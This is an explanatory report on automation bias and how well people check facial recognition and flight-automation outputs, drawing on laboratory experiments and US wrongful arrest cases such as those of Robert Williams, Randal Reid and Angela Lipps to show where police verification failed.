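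Kupfer and colleagues' own experiment used the instructions closest to the wording of a verification rule. They asked 93 people, most of them students, to choose job applicants using a dashboard that scored each one. The dashboard contained three planted errors per task, which participants could find only by opening the more detailed pages. One group read that similar systems made errors and that it was essential to check the scores. A second group read that the law required them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain it afterwards.

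In the first task, the people warned about errors opened an average of 15.2 of the pages that broke down an applicant's ratings, compared with 8.3 in a control group that got only basic instructions. The people told of their legal responsibility opened 10.5, which was not significantly more than the control group. In a questionnaire, they reported feeling more responsible, but this barely changed what they did. Participants who opened more of those pages tended to choose better applicants. The warning made no significant difference to how long people spent on the transcripts of applicants' chatbot interviews in the first task, or how often they clicked there. In the second task, the warned group spent about 32 seconds on the transcripts, compared with 15 in the control group, and clicked more often.

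The results may be mixed because telling people they are responsible for a decision makes them more careful only when that responsibility is new to them. Students in a laboratory normally answer to nobody, so having to justify a decision is a real change. Professional pilots already answer for their passengers' lives, and an experimenter can add little to that. Police officers are more like the pilots because they already know that a wrongful arrest can bring a complaint or a lawsuit. Another statement about responsibility is unlikely to make them more careful, especially in a vendor's policy that they may never have read.

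People also have to know before they decide that they will be held responsible. The students in the 2000 experiment knew in advance that they would answer for their accuracy, and this changed how they worked. Being blamed in a lawsuit two years later can have the same effect on officers only if they expect it while they are looking at the match.

The argument is also limited by what the responsible person is able to do. The students in the flight simulations could check a prompt by glancing at a gauge that was always right. An officer with a misread plate can do nearly the same by looking at the photograph, so it is reasonable to hold the officer responsible for looking. But a reviewer who has only two similar faces to compare has no good way of getting the answer right, even if they take full responsibility for it.

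### Instructions, prompts and a second person

Many departments would rather add a reviewer than rely on one officer's sense of duty. In a study published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested the effects of adding a second crew member and of instructing people to verify. Of the 144 students who took part, 48 worked alone and 96 in pairs. The flight task was much the same as before, with six chances to make each kind of error.

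The experimenters told a third of the crews that they could check the aid's prompts against the instruments, and told another third that they had to. They taught the remaining third about automation bias and the two errors it causes, and told them to verify every prompt. Half of all crews also saw the word "Verify" on the screen next to each prompt.

On average, participants followed 3.25 of the six wrong prompts. Skitka's NASA report gives the results by type of training:

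- Crews told that they could verify followed 3.84.
- Crews told that they must verify followed 3.31, a difference too small to be statistically significant.
- Crews taught about automation bias followed 2.59, significantly fewer than either of the other groups.

The word "Verify" on the screen had no effect, and neither did the second person. None of the measures reduced omission errors.

The second group's result is awkward for vendors, because their policies contain more or less the same instruction to verify. With 32 crews in each training group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit but would probably have detected a large one. Teaching people about the specific errors did help, which agrees with Kupfer and colleagues' finding on warnings. This is a reason to read Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion about training as meaning that training does not eliminate the bias. Even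 the crews with the best training followed about 43% of the wrong prompts.

More surprisingly, pairs did no better than people working alone. If two people each follow 3.25 of six wrong prompts, work independently, and either can stop a mistake, the pair should follow only about 1.8 of the six (29%). The two members of a crew therefore can't have been acting as independent checks.

Skitka discusses one likely reason, social loafing, which is the tendency to put in less effort in a group than alone. In an earlier study that the NASA report cites, people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. The crew experiment also gave the co-pilot a weak role, since the co-pilot had 75 multiplication problems to do and only the pilot could press the buttons. A better arrangement might have worked. A related NASA study still found automation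 bias among professional pilots flying in pairs, but it had no solo pilots for comparison.

The police equivalent of these crews is a detective who tells a colleague that the software has matched two faces, then asks whether the colleague agrees. The experiment is good evidence that this second opinion adds little. It did not test a reviewer who works alone, without knowing the first reviewer's answer, and the calculation above shows why that could help much more. But the same strong resemblance may still fool two independent reviewers, in which case even the 29% would be too optimistic.

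### From students to police officers

Most of this evidence comes from students with nothing at stake, and more recent work suggests that they may be a poor guide to how professionals behave. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that did not all used experts doing tasks that fitted their real work. Five of the nine that did recruited online workers, who are paid to finish quickly and had no stake in the answer.

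Kahn and colleagues found a similar difference among cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They gave 236 cadets a target identification task, offered them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and let them change their answers. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training in high-stakes decisions and in AI is a likely reason, but they could not prove it, and cadets differ from other people their age in other ways too.

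In the courts, a common complaint is that people ignore the software. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes frequent overrides of algorithmic recommendations about defendants. In one experiment it covers, judges followed a risk score's recommendation 70% of the time. Overriding the software is useful only if the person's judgment is better, and the review cites evidence that only some judges outperformed the algorithm. An officer who rejected half of all face or plate matches at random would reject half of the true matches along with half of the false ones.

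The most relevant experiment, reported in *'Just like I thought'* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023), gave 124 serving Dutch police officers descriptions of a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. A mock AI system predicted the offenders' escape routes and recommended where to position a patrol. The officers trusted and followed the recommendation when it agreed with their professional judgment, and distrusted it when it did not. Selten and colleagues call this confirmation bias, a preference for information that supports existing beliefs, and see no sign of blind trust in the AI. Explaining the AI's reasoning to the officers made no difference.

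An officer who knows the area may reject a bad suggestion, but a detective who already suspects somebody may accept a match too readily when that person's face appears on the candidate list. Researchers who work with police forces in England, writing for the University of Queensland (2026), argue from work they have not yet published that officers need to trust and mistrust AI recommendations at the same time. This is difficult when a recommendation supports an officer's existing suspicion.

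Officers reviewing face searches also usually lack what protected the Dutch officers, an opinion of their own. Experienced officers have some idea of how burglars leave a neighborhood, but they usually don't know who the stranger in a surveillance still is, so they can check the name at the top of the list only by comparing the two faces.

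## How well people check a face match proposed by software

An officer who reviews a face search compares photographs of strangers, which is much harder than recognizing a familiar face. *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) reports that people commonly get 10% to 20% of these comparisons wrong with good photographs, and more than 30% wrong when the photographs vary as much as they do in practice. These rates combine missed matches with false matches between different people, the mistake that can lead to a wrongful arrest.

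Comparing faces for a living does not reliably make people better at it. In one test that Carragher and Hancock cite, passport officers had the same average score as untrained people, and individual officers ranged from 57% correct, not far above guessing, to 95%. Notaries and supermarket cashiers also do no better than novices, according to Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*. German passport officers did outperform novices in one study, but those with more years in the job scored lower. An agency choosing reviewers would learn more from testing how well its staff compare faces than from their years of service.

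The laboratory experiments measure how many false matches people miss when they can only compare the faces. None of the participants could call a witness or look for an alibi, so we can't tell from the results how many false matches a full investigation would catch.

### Reviewing a list of lookalikes

The experiment closest to police work dates from 2015. As Carragher and Hancock describe it, commercial software searched a database of millions of images and returned the eight faces most similar to each probe image. Students, and passport officers who used face recognition in their daily work, then looked for the person among the eight. When the person was on the list, participants picked the right face 45% of the time. When the person was not on the list, they picked a stranger 55% of the time. The officers did no better than the students.

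Suppose a police force runs 100 searches, the culprit is in the database in half of them, and its reviewers perform like these participants. They would pick the culprit in about 22 searches and an innocent person in at least 27, so more than half of the names they passed to detectives would be wrong. If the culprit were in the database in 80 searches, they would pick the culprit in 36 and an innocent person in at least 11, so about a quarter of the names would be wrong. Newer software should help reviewers find culprits who are in the database, but when the culprit isn't there, it may only find closer lookalikes.

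Part of the difficulty is the number of faces. Let p be the chance that a reviewer wrongly accepts any one face, and k the number of faces on the list. If the reviewer judges each face independently, then:

**Chance of rejecting every wrong face = (1 − p)^k**

If a reviewer has about a 9.5% chance of wrongly accepting each of eight faces, the chance of rejecting all eight is 45%, which matches the experiment. A reviewer can therefore reject nine in ten wrong faces and still pick an innocent person in more than half of the searches where the culprit is absent. With 50 faces and the same error rate, the chance of rejecting them all is below 1%. That estimate is too pessimistic, because the fiftieth candidate looks less like the probe than the first. But Heyer and colleagues, whose 2018 experiment Carragher and Hancock cite, found that both novices and professional reviewers made more errors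 as the list grew longer.

The software adds to the problem because it tends to select lookalikes. An officer might mistake only 1 in 10,000 random strangers for the person in the photograph, but a database of 10 million people would contain about 1,000 such strangers. Software that ranks people by resemblance will tend to put them near the top, so the officer may be checking a list made up largely of people they would misidentify.

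This example assumes that people and software confuse the same faces, which is only partly true. Carragher and Hancock compared one algorithm's similarity scores with the judgments of 383 people who worked without its help. For pairs of different people, the correlation between the score and human accuracy was −0.27, so people did somewhat worse on pairs the algorithm scored as more alike. Because the correlation is weak, many pairs of strangers that the algorithm scores as similar look plainly different to a person. A human reviewer can catch those false matches, which is a good reason to have one.

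How the screen presents the list also matters. *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages* (Naser, Tessitore and colleagues, 2026) studied the system that Italian police use, which searches more than 10 million images, always returns 50 candidates and offers operators two layouts. In the study, 180 untrained people looked at a face for five seconds and then searched for it in lists of 50, half of which did not include it. On the lists without it, people picked fewer strangers when they saw several faces at once than when they saw four at a time or one at a time. Some early eyewitness research found the opposite, that showing photographs one by one reduced false picks. The 2026 test relied partly on memory and used some computer-generated faces, so the result may not apply to detectives who can see the probe image as they compare. Still, it is an example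 of how a design choice that the reviewer may not control can change the reviewer's error rate.

### When the software supplies an answer

Most other experiments use a simpler task, in which people see two faces and the software's decision on whether they match. This is more like checking a passport than searching a database, but it lets researchers measure how the software's decision influences the person.

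Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, gave 376 volunteers 12 face pairs on paper and asked how sure they were that each pair showed the same person. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which they believed came from a computer or from another human. The labels were right half the time, and each pair was labeled "same person" for half of these volunteers and "different people" for the other half.

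The labels barely changed overall accuracy, which stayed around 74%, but volunteers recognized 72% of true matches labeled "same person" and 66% of those labeled "different people". They could still tell the two kinds of pair apart equally well, but they required less resemblance to accept a match when the pair was labeled "same person". Howard's volunteers apparently did look at the faces, whereas people who followed a wrong prompt in the flight experiments had usually failed to look at the gauges.

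A label from a human had the same effect as one from a computer, even though more volunteers distrusted other people's ability to identify faces. So a detective who tells a colleague there is a match may influence the colleague's judgment about as much as the software would.

Howard and colleagues did not use real software, and their labels were wrong half the time, which may have made volunteers wary. Carragher and Hancock came closer to actual use in five preregistered experiments with 608 people recruited online. Each person compared 84 pairs of faces alone and then another 84, for which most participants also saw the software's answer. The researchers told them to correct any answer they thought was wrong. The answers came from a real algorithm that had made no mistakes on the test, so the researchers introduced errors by reversing its answer on a few pairs. In most of the experiments,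 they chose the pairs closest to the algorithm's threshold for declaring a match.

| Version of the software | People alone | People with the software | Software alone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gives its answer only | 75% | 83% | 98% |
| Also gives a similarity score | 76% | 87% | 98% |
| Less accurate, and people know how accurate | 77% | 84% | 93% |
| Less accurate, and people don't know how accurate | 74% | 81% | 93% |
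| Makes its errors on pairs that people find easy | 75% | 83% | 90% |
| Makes its errors on pairs that people find hard | 77% | 83% | 90% |

In every version, the software made people more accurate, but they would have done better by accepting all its answers. Participants in the first row got about 14 of 84 pairs wrong on average, while the software got only two wrong. Even if they accepted both of its errors, they must have overruled about 12 correct answers.

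This counts against the idea that people simply do what the computer suggests. So does the finding that a much worse version, right on only 55% of pairs, did not change people's accuracy, even when they knew only that the software would be right on "most" pairs. The participants seem to have noticed that its answers were poor and given them little weight.

But people were not good at telling which answers to overrule. In the fifth row of the table, the software's errors were on pairs that at least 89% of people had judged correctly on their own. Participants were less accurate on those pairs when they saw the software's wrong answer, although Carragher and Hancock had expected them to spot these errors and outperform the software.

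A police reviewer who overrules the software when it correctly answers "same person" loses a lead, while one who overrules a correct "different people" creates a false match that the software had avoided. Participants working alone leaned toward answering "different", which is safer for an innocent person.

### Time, trust and warnings

Giving reviewers more time may not be enough to protect them from the software's mistakes. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people each pair of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants gave an answer, saw the software's, and then made a final decision. The software's help improved their accuracy most when they had the least time, but its wrong answers lowered their accuracy at all three speeds. The researchers' earlier experiment, which used an easier set of faces, found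 no statistically significant effect of time pressure. Studies of other kinds of automation have also had mixed results.

Hua and colleagues also summarize an experiment in which 160 people worked with software that was right on 95% of pairs. Those who trusted the software more, relative to their own ability, gained more from it. This would be expected, since anyone who accepts all the software's answers will score 95%. A trusting reviewer can therefore have high overall accuracy while catching few of the errors that the review is meant to catch. Fifteen participants got every pair right, so it was possible to accept the software's correct answers and still reject its wrong ones.

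Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, tested whether a stated accuracy rate would make people more careful. Their 94 participants, recruited from universities, compared 48 pairs of faces alone and 144 with help from an algorithm that was right about 93% of the time. The screen gave the algorithm's accuracy as 95% for one block of the 144 pairs, 70% for another and unknown for a third. People were not significantly better at catching the algorithm's errors when its stated accuracy was lower. Across the three blocks, they were about 19 percentage points less accurate when the algorithm was wrong than when it was right.

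The algorithm actually made these errors, so the test is more realistic than one with reversed answers. But the 19-point gap is harder to interpret, because pairs that an algorithm gets wrong may also be difficult for people. Some of the gap would probably exist even if nobody saw the algorithm's answer.

Another possible remedy is to show people the similarity score, so that they can see which answers were close calls. Showing the score made no significant difference to accuracy in Carragher and Hancock's experiments. In an experiment by Kokje and colleagues with 75 people, it raised accuracy by about 1 point, but the gain came only from pairs the algorithm had judged correctly. When the algorithm was wrong, people were 29 points less accurate, and the score did not help them.

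Mueller and colleagues found more of a benefit. They tested 110 Londoners on 160 pairs of faces, only 16 of which showed different people, to imitate places where impostors are rare. Participants judged each pair alone and then again with the output of an error-free algorithm. Those who saw only "match" or "mismatch" became more inclined to answer "match" than those who saw the algorithm's score, and so made more mistakes on the 16 pairs of strangers. People who saw the score changed their confidence less when it was near the threshold for a match. That should help with borderline cases, but a close lookalike from a database of millions may score well above the threshold, which would make the reviewer more likely to accept it.

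Mueller and colleagues deliberately kept the share of strangers low. They cite an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which people missed nearly half of the mismatches when 10% of pairs were mismatched, compared with a quarter when 50% were. Kokje and colleagues found no significant effect of mismatch frequency among 78 people, but this was a weak test because the condition with the fewest mismatched pairs had only two.

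This problem is more relevant to a passport desk than to a candidate list, where at most a few of the faces can be the culprit's. It could still affect a detective who receives only the top candidate, because after a run of correct matches the detective may expect another.

### The share of false matches that people reject

The overall accuracy figures don't show how often reviewers reject the software's false matches, which is what matters most to an innocent person. Another study by the same group, *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), comes close to measuring this. Its 86 participants worked with an algorithm that was wrong on 7.5% of pairs. When the algorithm's answer appeared alongside the faces, participants accepted a wrong answer in 2.12% of all comparisons. They therefore accepted about 28% of the algorithm's errors (2.12 / 7.5) and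 rejected the other 72%. Their overall accuracy was about 92%, mostly because of the pairs the algorithm got right.

The table sets this beside the other experiments that allow a similar calculation.

| Experiment | What people had to reject | Rejected without seeing the answer | Rejected after seeing it |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Howard and colleagues | "Same person" labels on pairs of strangers | 81% | 75% |
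| Kokje and colleagues, advice shown with the faces | Errors of both kinds | 74% | 72% |
| Trust experiment with 160 people | Errors of both kinds | 78% | 56% |
| Candidate lists from 2015 | All eight faces, when the person was absent | Not measured | 45% |

Only the first row covers false matches between two faces and no other kind of error, and it probably overstates how well police reviewers would reject them. Howard and colleagues counted "not sure" as a rejection, whereas a police reviewer who is not sure may still pass the candidate on as a possible lead. The next two rows also include cases in which the software wrongly labeled two photographs of one person as different people. Both rows are based on very few errors, three per person in Kokje's experiment and two in the trust experiment. Carragher and Hancock's results don't yield a comparable percentage, but in their first experiment,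 wrongly labeling two pairs "same person" reduced accuracy on those pairs by an average of 15 points.

With those limits, the experiments suggest that people catch somewhere between half and three-quarters of the errors when they compare two faces, and fewer than half when they review a list. In the earlier hypothetical example of plate readers, operators caught either 90% or 50% of false alerts. Face reviewers appear to be closer to 50%, at least when they can only look at the faces.

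The last two columns help show whether false matches get through because the faces are hard to compare or because people defer to the software. In Kokje's experiment, people who had not yet seen the algorithm's answer made the same mistake as the algorithm on 26% of the pairs it got wrong. Most of the failures were therefore due to the difficulty of the faces, and seeing the answer added little. In the trust experiment, seeing the answer lowered the share of errors people caught by 22 points, so deference had a much larger effect. People who trusted the software went from catching about 78% of its errors to 53%. The decline was smaller among those who did not trust it, who still caught 67%.

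A reviewer with no automation bias could still miss about a fifth to a quarter of the errors in these tests. Training reviewers to be skeptical can help them catch errors they would have noticed without the software's suggestion, but it can't make lookalikes easier to tell apart.

Kokje and colleagues also tested a procedure meant to protect the reviewer's independence. People judged each pair without help first, saw the algorithm's answer only if it disagreed with theirs, and could then change their minds. Their overall accuracy was 93.2%, slightly above the algorithm's 92.5%, but they accepted about 38% of its errors, compared with 28% when they saw its answer from the start. On 26% of the pairs the algorithm got wrong, they had already made the same mistake, so no disagreement alerted them. On another 12%, they were right at first and then switched to the wrong answer. An agency that recorded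 the first judgment and treated a rejection as final would have avoided the errors caused by switching. It would also have lost some true matches, since people often switched to the right answer.

Checking a match could be easier or harder for police than it was for participants in these experiments. A detective has more at stake than an online participant, can study the photographs for longer, and may know something about the suspect's build or tattoos. But the experiments mostly used clear photographs of faces from small collections. A blurred surveillance still and the closest lookalike among millions of faces would be harder to compare than most of the pairs participants saw.

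### People who do much better

Mueller and colleagues identify two groups who are far better at this than the average participant. Forensic facial examiners are specialists trained to compare faces in detail, often to provide evidence in court. Super-recognizers are people with an unusual natural ability, whom researchers identify through tests.

In the 2015 candidate list experiment, examiners outperformed the students and passport officers by 20 percentage points but were still wrong on roughly a third of the lists. *A Forensic Facial Examiner and Professional Team Advantage* (2025) reports that examiners and teams of professionals also have an advantage when the faces are masked. Howard and colleagues report that super-recognizers require more resemblance than other people do before accepting a difficult pair as a match, which should protect innocent lookalikes.

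These results are the best evidence that visual comparison can be a real safeguard, but they also show that its quality depends on conditions. Howard and colleagues note that an examiner may spend weeks or months on a comparison. In a study that Hua and colleagues cite, even examiners were less accurate when they saw the faces for 2 seconds instead of 30.

Pooling judgments can improve accuracy further. Carragher and Hancock review research in which averaging many people's answers gave better results than the best individuals achieved alone. Kokje and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which combining the ratings of one examiner and one algorithm gave perfect accuracy. Unlike in the experiments where people did worse than the software they worked with, the examiner and the algorithm judged the faces separately, and a formula combined their ratings. When one rating was uncertain or wrong, the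 other could correct the result.

Discussing a decision is less effective than combining separate answers. Howard and colleagues cite a study in which pairs working together did no better than their more able member would have done alone, or did worse than two independent judgments should have. A department with two reviewers would therefore do better to have each record an answer before they discuss the match.

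Combining the reviewer's judgment with the algorithm's score is also less useful after a database search than in a test with fixed pairs. In the test, somebody else selected the two faces, so the score adds new evidence. A search lists a candidate because the algorithm gave that face a high score, so adding the score to the reviewer's judgment counts the resemblance twice and will favor the candidate whether or not they are the culprit. A second human who has not seen the ranking protects better against a false match.

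### Who checks the matches in police departments

Some police reviewers are trained examiners, who may do much better than the averages here. But neither a vendor's instruction to verify a match nor a bare lead-only rule requires an examiner to do the comparison. Naser and colleagues, some of whom work for the Italian forensic police, write that most operators of the Italian system are not experts in face matching, and that practitioners without specialist training often perform like novices. Italy is only one country, but the finding agrees with the results for passport officers elsewhere.

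None of these experiments measured how many false matches serving detectives reject in their own cases. Professional experience could raise or lower that number. Carragher and Hancock point out that people who use the software every day may take the task more seriously than paid volunteers do, but that long experience with an accurate system can also build trust and make people rely on it more.

The passport officers are the closest comparison to an ordinary detective. They did this work for a living and reviewed real search results, yet they picked a stranger from most of the lists that did not contain the right person. A detective who accepts a lookalike may have compared the faces as well as most people could. But the detective has more control over the next steps, including whether to look for an alibi before seeking an arrest.

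## From face search to wrongful arrest: where the checks failed

A detective who accepts a lookalike as a match usually has to convince other people before anyone makes an arrest. A witness may view a photo lineup, a supervisor and a prosecutor may read the file, and a judge decides whether to sign a warrant. Any of them could catch the mistake, but only if they learn something about the suspect that doesn't come from the match, and most stages give them little chance to do that.

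| Stage | What the person works from | Independent information that can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Software searches the database | The probe image | None |
| Analyst chooses from the candidate list | The probe and the candidates' photographs | Little, unless the analyst knows the facts of the case |
| Detective compares the photographs | The same images, plus anything the detective looks up | Alibi, location, vehicle, tattoos, fingerprints |
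| Witness views a photo lineup | Memory of the culprit | The memory, though the lineup tests the same resemblance |
| Detective applies for a warrant | The case file | None, and the detective may leave facts out |
| Prosecutor and judge review the application | The detective's written account | None, unless they ask for more |

### Robert Williams and the stolen watches

In October 2018, a man stole five watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. Police arrested Robert Williams for the theft in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours. The most detailed account, the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) in his lawsuit against the city, gives only his side, but Detroit's police chief at the time called the detective's work "sloppy". The prosecutor also apologized and said the police investigation had not justified the charge, according to PBS's *Detroit police challenged over face recognition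 flaws*.

The probe image, a still from a store camera, showed the thief in a baseball cap and not facing the lens. The Michigan State Police ran the search, and Jennifer Coulson, a trained image examiner for the state, picked Williams from hundreds of candidates. She later testified, "I loved his facial hair growth pattern, the thickness of his lips," according to The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025). Most police departments would be glad to have a trained examiner make this choice, but Coulson still chose the wrong man.

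The state's report to Detroit carried a warning in capitals that the result was only an investigative lead, not probable cause (the reasonable grounds that US law requires for an arrest), and that police needed to investigate further. The report left out the similarity score and the other candidates, so the detectives couldn't see how many other men resembled the thief about as closely. The photograph of Williams came from an expired driver's license. Michigan also had a newer photograph of him on file, but it did not come up as a likely match.

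Donald Bussa, the detective who took over the case, tried and failed to arrange a lineup with people who had been in the store. A salesperson had talked to the thief face to face for about 25 seconds. Bussa turned instead to a security contractor who had only watched the video. According to the complaint, another detective had already told her about the face match, and Bussa stood a few feet away while she compared a still from the video with six photographs. Her choice was therefore another comparison based on the same poor footage as the search, not an identification from memory.

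Bussa wrote his warrant request the same day. He reported that the contractor had identified Williams but omitted that she had never seen the thief. A timekeeping sergeant with no investigative experience approved the request because nobody in Bussa's chain of command was in the office. The prosecutor's office and a magistrate then approved it without seeing the video. By then six people had passed the match along, and Bussa had not checked where Williams was during the theft.

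Williams was driving home from work, outside Detroit. Police also had a license plate from other store thefts that Bussa thought the same man had committed, but nothing tied it to Williams. After the arrest, Williams held the still beside his face, and the officers questioning him realized he was not the man in it.

In April 2019, Detroit's crime intelligence unit added another check that might have helped, requiring a second trained examiner to review each lead. But the search for the watch thief took place in March, the unit did not apply the rule to older leads, and detectives outside the unit were not required to know about it. James Craig, the police chief at the time, has estimated that the technology used by itself would misidentify people 96% of the time. If he was even roughly right, avoiding a wrongful arrest depended almost entirely on the investigation that Bussa was supposed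 to do.

### Why a lineup repeats the match

A photo lineup typically shows a witness the suspect among five other people, called fillers. It works best when police found the suspect through something unrelated to appearance, such as a tip about a stolen watch for sale. If the tip is wrong, the innocent suspect should look no more like the thief than the fillers do, so the witness has no reason to pick him over them. After a face search, however, the suspect is in the lineup because he looks like the thief. Even if he is innocent, a witness with a good memory and no wish to please the police may pick him because of that resemblance.

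The value of the witness's choice as evidence depends on a ratio:

**Strength of a pick = chance of picking a guilty suspect / chance of picking an innocent suspect**

Suppose witnesses pick a guilty suspect 60% of the time and an innocent suspect named in a bad tip 10% of the time. A pick is then six times as likely if the suspect is guilty. If a face search of a large database instead produces an innocent suspect who closely resembles the culprit, witnesses might pick him 50% of the time, and the ratio falls to 1.2. If the other evidence makes a suspect 50% likely to be guilty, a pick raises that to about 86% after a tip, but only to about 55% after a face search. These numbers are invented, but lineup experiments by Argueta and colleagues found an effect in this direction.

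Gary Wells, a psychologist at Iowa State University who studies eyewitness errors, told The Washington Post that a face search may find someone many people could not tell apart from the culprit. "Of course they're going to pick him," he said.

Police can make this worse by steering the witness, as they did in St. Louis with a security guard whose attackers had left him with a brain injury. The guard said he remembered little. He put the photo of Christopher Gatlin, whom a face search had suggested, in the discard pile and pointed to another man. A detective then encouraged him to picture the two men in a stocking cap, and he chose Gatlin. His choice was the only evidence police had when they filed their complaint. A judge later watched the video of the lineup and threw out the identification. By then Gatlin had spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on release.

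Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff in February 2023, three years after they arrested Williams. According to the ACLU, the warrants for Woodruff, Williams and Michael Oliver, whom Detroit police arrested in July 2019, each rested solely on a false match and a lineup. Under the intelligence unit's procedures, a face match had been only a lead since April 2019, so police had to investigate further, and a lineup could pass for that. But Woodruff's lineup added no evidence independent of her appearance, which the face match already relied on.

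Woodruff was eight months pregnant. Yu and Wessler, of the ACLU's Speech, Privacy, and Technology Project, list her pregnancy among the visible differences between people police arrested and the suspects they sought. A photograph of her face could not have shown it, but an officer who visited her before requesting a warrant would have noticed it immediately.

Wessler (2024) argues in *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests* that the extra steps police take after a match can make its unreliability worse. This is a fair criticism of lineups, but not of every extra step. A suspect's resemblance to someone else does not make a work schedule or a phone's location misleading.

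### What reaches the judge

A judge deciding on a warrant normally relies on the police's written account, which may not mention the face search. In Jefferson Parish, Louisiana, Detective Andrew Bartholomew was investigating the theft of expensive purses from a consignment shop when he ran an image from the shop's surveillance footage through Clearview's software. It returned Randal Reid, a Georgia man who had never been to Louisiana. In his sworn application, Bartholomew attributed the identification to "a credible source", according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error*. A judge would probably take that to mean a person who knew something about the theft, and would have no reason to ask whether Reid merely looked like the thief.

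A Baton Rouge detective then used Bartholomew's identification of Reid to get a second warrant for a similar theft. Both warrants depended on the same face search, though it now looked as if two agencies had separately come to suspect Reid.

Police in Georgia stopped Reid the day after Thanksgiving in 2022, and he spent six days in jail. Investigators had not checked where he was at the time of the theft, and his phone records later placed him in Georgia. The sheriff's office withdrew the warrants after his lawyer pointed out physical differences between Reid and the man in the video. The office had also obtained warrants for two other people over the same theft, again citing "a credible source", and later withdrew them.

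Reid alleged that the sheriff's office had no formal policy on facial recognition. If so, the duty to verify the match would have come from Clearview's terms. Under an older version of those terms, users had to verify all results independently. After Reid's release, a deputy chief told commanders in a January 2023 memo that an arrest needed evidence besides a face match.

Detectives also may not learn that a match came from facial recognition. Yu and Wessler describe the case of Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma woman whom Maryland police wanted for bank fraud. A bank investigator emailed an image of the suspect to a national list of police and private investigators, and someone on the list ran a face search and replied with Williams's name. The bank investigator told police in one county that the identification came from facial recognition, but told two other counties only that someone had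 "recognized" her as a suspect in the first county's case. Detectives compared the photographs and thought the two women looked alike. Williams spent six months in jail, although she had social media posts tagged to locations in Oklahoma.

In another case, the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) alleges that a detective withheld plate reader results pointing away from the suspect. In many of the cases The Washington Post reviewed, police wrote in their complaint only that someone had identified the suspect, not how. The judge then cannot ask the most useful question, which is what evidence police have apart from the face match.

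### Angela Lipps and the fake ID

In April and May 2025, a woman used false identification to take money from several banks around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighboring West Fargo, working on a similar case, ran the photograph from a fake ID through Clearview's software. According to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026), the software returned a social media picture of Angela Lipps, who lived in Tennessee. The West Fargo police passed the result to Fargo's detectives.

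Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, admitted in MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) that the detectives had wrongly assumed West Fargo also searched with surveillance photographs of the woman in the bank. Someone who uses a fake ID may not be the person pictured on it, so a search of the ID photograph could at best identify the person in the picture. If the forger had used a real picture of Lipps, a correct match would still have led police to the wrong woman.

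A Fargo detective checked the match by comparing the surveillance video with Lipps's social media and driver's license photographs, according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026). PPC Land's *AI facial recognition locked up the wrong woman for 5 months* reports that a detective wrote in court documents that her face, body type and hairstyle appeared to match. Lipps disputes this in her lawsuit, citing differences in build, facial features and tattoos.

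US Marshals arrested her at gunpoint on July 14, while she was babysitting a neighbor's children. She was held in Tennessee until the end of October, partly because of an unrelated probation matter, and then in North Dakota, where she could not pay a $100,000 bond. Her lawyer produced bank records showing that she was in Tennessee at the time of the thefts. A Fargo detective interviewed her on December 19, 158 days after her arrest, according to a Fargo police timeline reproduced in *Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective* (Coen, 2026). She was released five days after the interview.

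Fargo police say they did not know until December 5 that Lipps was in custody. But an email shows that six of their detectives received notice of the arrest in July, according to Kramer in *Attorney discusses potential lawsuit after Tennessee grandmother jailed by facial recognition error*.

Lipps alleges that Fargo's police department had no policy on facial recognition, while West Fargo's let only specially trained officers use it and prohibited arrests based solely on a match, according to Carmenaty's *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, detective over wrongful arrest* (2026). She also alleges that the detective, Lucas Heck, knew she lived in Tennessee and did not disclose that the search had used the ID photograph. Fargo denies all of her allegations and has asked the court to dismiss the case, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million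 suit* (2026).

Each organization could point to a check that was someone else's responsibility. A&E's *AI Sent an Innocent Grandma to Jail for 5 Months* (2026) reports that Clearview describes its product as a source of leads, not identifications. West Fargo's police chief said the receiving agency was responsible for investigating the lead, according to KVRR's *Fargo Police admit errors in Angela Lipps investigation, implement new AI policy*. Zibolski acknowledged errors but noted that a prosecutor and a judge had reviewed the case for probable cause, calling this "the criminal justice system at work."

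The case went through the normal steps, as Zibolski says, but those steps gave the prosecutor and judge no independent way to discover that the search had used the wrong photograph. The Fargo detectives could have found out most easily, by asking West Fargo which image it had searched.

### The known cases and the Post's investigation

Yu and Wessler count 14 people whom US police wrongfully arrested between February 2019 and August 2025 after relying on an incorrect face match. In at least seven cases, police followed the search with a lineup that the match had tainted. In others, including Kimberlee Williams's, the only confirmation was an officer's own comparison of the photographs.

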